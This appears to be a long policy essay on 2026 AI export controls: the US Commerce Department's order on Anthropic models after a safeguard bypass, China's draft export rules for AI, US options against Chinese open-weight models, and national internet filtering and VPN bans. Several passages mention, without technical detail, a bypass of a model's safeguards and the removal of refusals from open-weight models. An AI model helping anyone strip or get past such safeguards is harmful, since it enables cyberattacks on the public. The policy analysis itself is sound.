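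The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the shutdown would have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected users' nationality in advance. This is probably true, but Anthropic would have had to keep personal records on every user in case the government issued such an order. Thieves would have reason to target those records, just as cryptographers in 1997 expected them to target stores of encryption keys.

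Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the model, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The Commerce Department probably chose this test because export law gives it authority over foreigners and foreign destinations.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and that Fable 5 remained unavailable.

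Anthropic could comply with this version of the rule because it had to identify about a hundred organisations instead of hundreds of millions of people. The listed organisations had contracts and addresses, and their foreign employees no longer needed separate permission. The burden fell on everyone outside the list, including foreign governments. Britain's prime minister had asked for an exemption and President Trump had refused, according to Gizmodo.

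The government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious bypasses, and to provide computing power for government research.

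Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick did not define these conditions or give the company a right to a hearing or an appeal. Ten days before the June order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models. In Spencer Fane's view, the threat of criminal penalties makes the supposedly voluntary system coercive.

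The June order created a strong technical need for identity checks, but the government did not demand them. It accepted a list of approved organisations instead, and later promises from the developer. The case is also a poor example of an enforcement-need slope because Anthropic obeyed the order immediately and at great cost. The government's influence over new models still grew. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

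### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the method was familiar but no earlier letter had been so broad.

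Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might treat as the export. The model's weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. The model's individual answers might also count, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. The order restricted the third, access to the running model, which has the weakest legal basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, so the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them.

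*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. Under the regulations, a foreigner in the United States receives an export only if somebody releases technology or source code to them. A Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights, the design or the code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

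The department could reply that a user can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, using its answers to train another model. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, from which an expert can sometimes recover the original source. The regulations still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is useful but not exact, because distillation can be cheap enough to do on a large scale, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories have done it.

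Lutnick also relied on a section about military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, and applied it to foreigners of every nationality. According to the essay, the 2025 rule would have given the department a category for model weights if the administration had not withdrawn it. The essay also suggests that a separate exclusion for widely distributed software might protect Anthropic. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict use through a chatbot at all.

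Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the order a week later, so Anthropic got its models back without having to win this argument. Lifting the order also probably removed most of the reason for a ruling.

### New danger or any dangerous ability

Even if the government has the legal power, it needs a test for when to use it. Hoefer distinguishes two. Under an incremental test, officials ask whether a model would let an adversary do something that other available models would not. Under a capability test, they ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the incremental test. Under the capability test, it would not matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities.

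Hoefer supports neither test outright. He accepts that waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting too late, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But the capability test could cover nearly every leading model. He also expects officials to drift towards it because it is easier to apply than the incremental test, which requires them to know what every rival model in the world can do. This drift is another way a narrow control can expand without anyone breaking its rules.

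Critics of the order also argued that it would harm American AI companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say the order locked most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff there were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. They also describe Z.ai's release of its open-weight GLM-5.2 a day after the order as a response to it. Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the order affected at most the timing and the advertising. They are more convincing when they argue that foreign customers would look for models Washington could not switch off, for which open-weight models are the obvious choice.

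### China's draft of October 2026

Many of those open weights come from China, and in August it was unclear whether the Chinese government would keep allowing their release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued that the government could already stop Chinese companies from publishing weights and had chosen not to, but had not settled how to balance openness and security. He thought it might change its mind if AI-assisted hacking threatened Chinese interests.

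On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce, together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. The proposal is Announcement 48 of 2026. It would ban some exports outright, including AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, and require licences for others. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the licence requirement would cover the weights of the most advanced models, along with unpublished material such as source code and training methods. A model would need to meet only one of three tests:

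| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses capable models that took less computation to train |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max | A developer can build a slightly smaller model |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on the ranking | The draft does not name a ranking |

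The size test matters because Chinese developers are short of chips and often save training computation with designs like Qwen3-235B's, which use only some of the weights for each token. The ranking test does not go out of date as a fixed compute threshold does, because there will always be a top ten, but it would keep covering the leading models whether or not they were dangerous. It also allows rankings by how often people use a model or how efficiently its developer trained it, so a fairly weak but popular model might need a licence.

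Part of the proposal took effect at once. Until the new list is final, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and must also register exports already under way. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad or passes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The form also asks about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to publishing weights, but companies have to judge for themselves whether it does. ChinaTalk also suggests that the government is collecting information before deciding what to license.

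The ministry said foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other hosted services without a licence, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Chinese companies would not have to check users' nationality, whereas Anthropic would have had to in June. The draft also excludes technology that is already public, so people could keep the weights they had downloaded. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, though there is no evidence that it hurried because of the draft.

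The ministry promised to clear open-source models immediately once the developer had filed the paperwork. If it keeps that promise, the licence would be little more than a notification, much like the email that American publishers of encryption code had to send after January 2000. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice, Shivam reports. The consultation ran until 15 November, and two days later Bloomberg still described the controls as a draft proposal.

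### What Chinese developers changed

By then several developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg found that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot had done the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

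The draft does not explain all of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Alibaba may have kept its weights back to sell access to the model, as American companies do. The developers had other reasons to worry about hacking, since the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Still, several companies made similar changes within weeks of the proposal, so it probably had some effect.

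Removing hacking abilities also fits the proposal better than withholding weights does. A developer that removes them can keep publishing its models and avoid the outright ban on attack tools, though a leading model might still need a licence. Removal protects the public less if other people can put the abilities back. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of training was a good compromise but could not remove the risk completely.

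### Export controls at the right chokepoints

In September, Khawam started from the June order and argued that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The Chinese draft makes his argument easier to judge. In both countries, officials acted on a handful of companies that still controlled their models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model was on servers it controlled. A Chinese developer can hold back or alter a model until it publishes the weights. After that, the chokepoints are the companies that supply chips or run models for customers.

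Applying export controls to the downloads themselves would be much harder. An export licence normally depends on who receives the goods and where, but sites such as Hugging Face let people download a model without proving who they are. To keep a model from certain countries, the site would have to check every downloader's identity and forbid them to share the file. The model would then no longer be open-weight in any useful sense. American regulators required similar checks for online encryption code in 1996 and dropped them in 2000.

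The checks would also probably fail to keep the file contained. Meta approved researchers individually for its first LLaMA models, and the weights leaked within about a week. If each approved recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 100 recipients, and a leak would be almost certain with 10,000.

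China's draft would let the government avoid checking downloaders by making one decision about each model before release. Refusing a licence would amount to a publication ban, even within China, because a developer cannot put weights on a public website for Chinese users without foreigners getting them too. Approving a licence would leave access completely open. The government might still need to monitor individual users if someone leaked a model it had refused to license.

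The harm from a leak depends on the rule's purpose. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on advanced models as mainly protecting Chinese technology from foreign competitors. Such a rule can still work despite some leaks, because large foreign companies would hesitate to build products on stolen weights and Chinese companies would keep most of their unpublished methods. Leaks matter more for the ban on exporting attack tools, since one copy could be enough for a serious attack.

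## The American debate over Chinese open-weight models

Officials in Washington cannot order a Chinese developer to withhold its weights, as Chinese officials could under Beijing's draft, so they have to target access and use in the United States. In the second half of 2026 they discussed many ways to keep published weights from American users or make companies reluctant to use them, but by early December they had adopted almost none.

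### Kimi K3 and the July alarm

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. During those eleven days Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, but no American official had authority over the company. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that it scored 57 on an Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed American model and six ahead of GLM-5.2. By then, Chinese models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different companies' models, was close to 60%, nearly three times what it had been in January.

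Some officials feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models, and others that hackers would use them. Several also accused Chinese developers of distilling their models from American ones. How thoroughly a rule must be enforced depends on which of these worries it is meant to address. Keeping Chinese models out of most large companies would reduce dependence even if thousands of people ignored the rule, but a few hackers with copies could defeat a rule meant to keep the models from hackers.

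Press reports in July described several options. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions a possible executive order on open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban.

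A ban on specific models would go out of date quickly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after Kimi K3, so officials would have to assess and ban a new flagship every few months, along with any models others had built from the old one.

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, written with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer differs sharply from one option to the next:

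| Option | Who would have to act | How officials would find a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in government systems | Agencies and their contractors | Purchasing records and software inventories | Covers DeepSeek in civilian agencies; lawmakers want more |
| Ban in critical infrastructure | Operators of power grids, banks and similar services | Inspections by each industry's regulator | Recommended by two House committee chairmen |
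| Entity List or sanctions | Companies that deal with a listed developer | Export and payment records | Zhipu (Z.ai) is listed; no developer listed over distillation as of October |
| Compulsory disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | Audits, tip-offs and comparison with cloud bills | Under discussion |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Searches of catalogues and stored files | Proposed by commentators |
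| Penalties for downloading | Anyone with an internet connection | Download logs or searches of computers | In a 2025 bill that has not passed |

### Government systems and critical infrastructure

A government has the most control over its own offices. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2025, would stop agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies* explains that a federal council would keep a list of such products.

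Even in the United States, officials do not always know which AI models they are running. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. The FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

Contractors are harder to supervise because the American products they use may be built on Chinese models. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX, a large federal contractor, has since bought Anysphere. A ban on Chinese models in contract work would have to specify whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese, and every contractor whose programmers use Cursor would need to know.

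Regulators already inspect many critical infrastructure operators, so they could add a question about AI models to existing checks. The chairmen of the House committees propose removing Chinese models only from sensitive functions. That would limit the burden, but someone would have to decide, for example, whether a hospital's appointment system is sensitive.

### The Entity List and sanctions

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. The list restricts what others may send to a company, such as chips or controlled software, and downloading a file that the company has already published sends nothing to it. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, therefore probably overstates the effect when it says that listing the laboratories would have effectively banned American companies from using their models without a licence. Zhipu, which releases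 models as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to publish weights. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for its investigation in July 2026 without any sign that the listing got in the way. A listing might still deter cautious companies from using a laboratory's models.

Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a developer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and Beijing vowed to retaliate, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Sanctions would stop payments for a developer's hosted service. They could also affect large companies that run the weights themselves, because some newer Chinese licences require big commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement with the developer. A small company that downloads a free copy from an American website might have no dealings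 with the developer for sanctions to prohibit.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The 1977 law on emergency economic powers exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether weights qualify. Representative Bill Huizenga's bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and to consider using the Entity List or the 1977 law against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any developer on the Entity List for distillation.

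### Finding out what companies run

On 20 November Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Their first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy but that much of the use is hard to track. They compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying from it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. Officials could find that equipment on radio towers, but a model is harder to trace because somebody can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

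The available figures are poor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. It relays the committees' warning that such data could "drastically understate" actual use, because OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines. The data could also overstate use, since OpenRouter's customers shop around among models and so are probably more willing than most companies to choose a cheap Chinese one.

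The committees learned most about three companies that answered their questions. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built on Kimi. All three said they chose models based on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Buying access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, but the committees did not calculate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own servers.

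The chairmen's evidence of danger is more mixed. Uren calls the section on risk "a bit handwavy" because it warns of problems that ordinary security tests might miss but doesn't show that those problems exist. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and checks the files before using them. The evidence on hacking is stronger. The chairmen cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen also say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity, although Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

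The 12 recommendations fall into five groups. The first is about building American alternatives, and the second is headed "Know What Is Running". The others cover sharing threat information, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. Yeni Şafak reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop operators from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These limits apply to particular uses, so a private company could still run Kimi for its ordinary business.

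Reuters reported in November that the Trump administration's Treasury and White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

Officials would struggle to check such statements, since a company that hides its use looks the same from outside as one with nothing to disclose. They could rely on whistleblowers or compare statements with cloud bills, but a company running Qwen on its own servers would have no such bills. The government would also have to decide how much further training makes a Chinese model American. These gaps would matter little if the aim were only to embarrass well-known brands, which have reputations to protect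 and many employees who might talk.

A notice could also mislead customers. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology whom Semafor cites, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. If Airbnb runs Qwen through an American provider, as it says it does, its customers' messages need not go to Alibaba.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Because the weights of Chinese open models are public, any company with servers can offer the models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks as hosts. These four companies and Hugging Face are few enough that a government could send each one an order.

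Such an order could require two things of a cloud company. The easier one is to remove a model from the catalogue where customers choose models by name, which officials could check by looking at the website. The harder one is to stop customers from running the model on rented machines. A cloud company normally does not look at the programs and files its customers put on those machines, so it would have to start scanning their storage, including the files of customers who have nothing to do with AI.

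Most people would need a cloud host to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but a large company can buy a suitable server. Smaller models can run on laptops. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that more than thirty laptops due in the autumn of 2026 have up to 128 gigabytes of memory and can run models of about 120 billion weights. An order to Hugging Face would not stop laptop owners from downloading a model from ModelScope, Alibaba's download site. To prevent that, the government would have to filter internet traffic at the border.

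### Penalties for downloading

Senator Josh Hawley proposed the broadest measure in January 2025, during the excitement over DeepSeek. His bill would have prohibited imports of AI technology developed in China. Journalists and lawyers pointed out that downloading a model could count as importing it, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

A rule like this would cover anyone with an internet connection. Hugging Face could give investigators its download logs, which would identify some people. But users can download many models without an account, and a VPN would hide their IP address. Someone who used a foreign site or copied the file from a friend would leave no record with any American company. Officials could then find the file only by searching computers, and they would need some reason to choose whose.

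The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, one that an American startup has improved, or a modified version on a server in Europe. It recommends regulating what people do with models instead of banning them. Restricting models also raises a constitutional difficulty. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

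### Whether driving a model underground is enough

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best-developed case that a ban could work. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls banning open models as a category a terrible idea. He proposes instead that every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, go through a safety review, and that the government ban those that fail.

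The usual objection to a ban, which MacCarthy quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people made the same complaint about gun laws, and that governments ban copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. He adds that a banned model would not necessarily be easy to obtain, because people would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and American law applies to both. He argues that a ban would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards.

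MacCarthy is probably right about ordinary companies. A bank would not run a model that its cloud provider had dropped and its lawyers had forbidden. But a ban on hosting the model would deter fewer attackers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 American companies and 50 criminal groups would use the model if it were legal, and that the ban deterred 99% of the companies and 20% of the groups. The remaining users would be 1,000 companies and 40 groups, so the ban would nearly end commercial dependence on the model but do little about crime. Those 40 groups matter most to MacCarthy because his main concern is safety.

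His own comparisons support the same conclusion. Copyright enforcement made piracy inconvenient, but much of it continued. Gun laws have an advantage that a weights ban would lack, because seizing a gun removes it from circulation, while the police would have to find every copy of a file.

MacCarthy accepts part of this. He says the real enforcement problem is offshore servers, along with companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. That could influence a developer with American customers, such as Moonshot, but it would not help with a model whose weights are already public.

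MacCarthy is less convincing about safeguards. The safety review would test a model with its refusals in place, but other people can then remove them. The House chairmen say people can do this to GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by distillation or fine-tuning. But a closed model's developer can watch for that and close the account. The review would be more useful if it tested what an open-weight model can do with its refusals removed.

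### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July a group of American technology companies published a joint letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying for the most expensive ones, and give customers control over their own data. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They want targeted legal remedies for the misuse of distillation, but no limits on the technique itself.

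The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders, because the company's investigators could use GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused to help. The claim that openness improves safety is harder to assess, because outsiders who find a flaw in an open model cannot fix the copies other people already have.

The letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Most had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models, Amazon and Microsoft sell access to open-weight models, Hugging Face's business is sharing them, and DoorDash uses Kimi. Two days before the letter, 179 startups and founders had sent the White House their own. In a survey they cited, nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products, so a ban would have directly raised those founders' costs.

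OpenAI, which sells closed models, joined the letter within days. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that companies with closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Trump adviser David Sacks is among the critics who warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

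Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks American companies' use of Chinese models does not affect that danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret. His second worry is misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He agrees that open weights raise this risk, but thinks that stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce it, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

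This is essentially Peng's objection, made by a company that would gain from a ban. Amodei wants three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He writes that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree.

He rejects the signatories' view that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He would settle the question by testing models before release. Testing is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it would not show whether releasing the model would help defenders or attackers more.

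Amodei's proposals also suit his company. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that the proposals favour whoever already owns computing power. His public position does not contradict the report of private lobbying, since a company can oppose a blanket ban and still ask for narrower restrictions.

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Companies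 that want cheap, adaptable models would then have less reason to choose Chinese ones, much as music streaming gave people less reason to pirate songs, but hackers would have no particular reason to switch. The House chairmen also put building an American alternative first.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

In November the Commerce Department restricted the developers' access to computing power without restricting American users. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain data centres outside the United States that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. Some operators already doing this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The department has to deal only with data-centre operators,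 whose large customers are easy to identify.

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain available under the rule, but it may delay later models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late a week after the rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that American companies' measures against distillation would affect some laboratories sooner, because distillation mostly helps with the training that refines an existing model.

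Companies that use open-weight models remained worried about Congress. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to the models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

How long the data-centre rule holds Chinese developers back depends partly on Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei chips. Triolo expects to know in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

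## National internet filtering and VPN bans

A state that wanted to keep its residents from downloading a model from a foreign website would have to filter internet traffic at its borders. China has done this for more than two decades, and Russia has been building a comparable system since 2019. Both governments first banned certain websites, then restricted the tools people used to reach them. Several democracies have considered limiting the same tools, mostly to stop people from evading age checks on pornography, but have not gone nearly as far.

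### How a national filter works

To open a website, a computer looks up the site's numerical address, connects to that address, sends the site's name and then exchanges encrypted data. A national filter can interfere at each of these steps.

The easiest method is to answer the lookup with a false address. This only affects lookups that the state can tamper with, so networks can also drop all traffic to the real address. But a site can move to a new address, and blocking a shared address also blocks unrelated sites, as Spain's football blocks did. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, Telegram kept changing addresses. Roskomnadzor, the Russian internet regulator, blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and other cloud companies before it gave up, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026).

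Equipment that inspects traffic can block more precisely. Most encrypted connections start by sending the website's name unencrypted, so the equipment can cut connections to one site without blocking others at the same address. A VPN hides the name, but its data packets often differ in size and timing from those of ordinary browsing, and the equipment can check for these differences.

Banks, exporters and universities also use VPNs, and a filter cannot easily distinguish their connections from those of people evading it. A state that blocked everything resembling a VPN would damage its own economy. It can instead license some services, usually on condition that the authorities can monitor them, and ban the rest. Each step has a technical reason, because people are using the gap left by the previous one, but together the steps lead the state to supervise encrypted communication in general.

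### China's filter and its VPN rules

In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of code, work logs and internal messages leaked from two organisations behind China's filter, the company Geedge Networks and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the filter's history. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that Geedge's main product sits directly in the path of traffic at major data centres and can handle a whole country's traffic. The advocacy group Human Rights in China reports in *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* that several provinces, including Xinjiang, run their own filters in addition to the national one. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* describes records of foreign connections getting through the filter.

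Since the 1990s, Chinese law has required all traffic with other countries to pass through gateways that the state controls. In January 2017 the industry ministry required companies that sell cross-border VPN connections to get its approval, and that summer Apple removed unapproved VPN apps from its Chinese store. Courts have sent some VPN sellers to prison. Most users who attract police attention get a warning or a small fine, but one programmer lost three years' salary for using a VPN, according to L-Squared's article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*.

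On 31 January 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published a draft law on cybercrime. Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, explains that it would forbid anyone to make, sell, provide or use software with the function of evading official supervision, whatever their intentions. The police could fine people who provide such tools up to 500,000 yuan (about $72,500) and detain offenders for up to 15 days without a court hearing. The draft has no explicit exemption for companies' own VPNs.

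Nie thinks the government is turning to penalties because it has recognised that technical blocking is no longer enough. That would make the draft an example of an enforcement-need slope, although the ministry justifies the draft by pointing to the growth of online crime in general. The consultation closed in March, and Nie expects the law to pass by late 2027.

### How many people get past the Chinese filter

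Earlier estimates of VPN use in China ranged from 3% to 30% of internet users. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, narrowed the range with leaked Geedge reports on two internet providers in Xinjiang, covering January to July 2023. On average, about 4% of the traffic that crossed the region's border went to or came from another country, which they treat as an upper limit on VPN use. For a lower limit, they counted the internet addresses in the region that contacted Google, which is blocked in China. There were about 48,000 on an average day. Doubling that to allow for a provider missing from the data gives roughly 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population.

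One estimate puts the share of people using VPNs in Xinjiang in the low single digits. Elsewhere in China, where people have less to fear, the share might be two or three times as high, but it is probably still below 10%.

The 4% ceiling is on VPN traffic, so the share of people using VPNs could be higher. If a tenth of the population used a VPN for a few minutes a day, they could easily account for less than 4% of traffic. The region is also unusual, since the authorities there have harshly punished people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones. Low use does not mean low demand, either. For a few weeks in May and June 2023, WhatsApp became reachable on one of the two networks for unclear reasons, and the number of users there grew by several orders of magnitude.

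Getting past the filter has probably become harder since. In April 2026 a technology company in Suzhou received notice of a special campaign against unauthorised cross-border connections, which the authorities would cut off at once with no time to correct the problem, according to Chinascope (2026). LetsVPN, a well-known VPN service, left mainland China at the end of that month. HRIC (2026) described leaked documents indicating that the filter can now recognise which VPN product somebody is using, so officials could see which ones still work and concentrate on those. It also cited a company's description of a system, installed at universities, that flags staff and students in real time when they visit foreign websites. These reports rely on documents rather than measurements, so it is unclear how many people have lost access.

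### The block on Hugging Face

China has also blocked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights. Rest of World (2024) reported that researchers who monitor the filter dated the start of the block to 7 May 2023. Users said that service came back for a while, but it had stopped again by 12 September. In October the company confirmed the problem to Matsakis (2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*) and said it could do little about government regulations.

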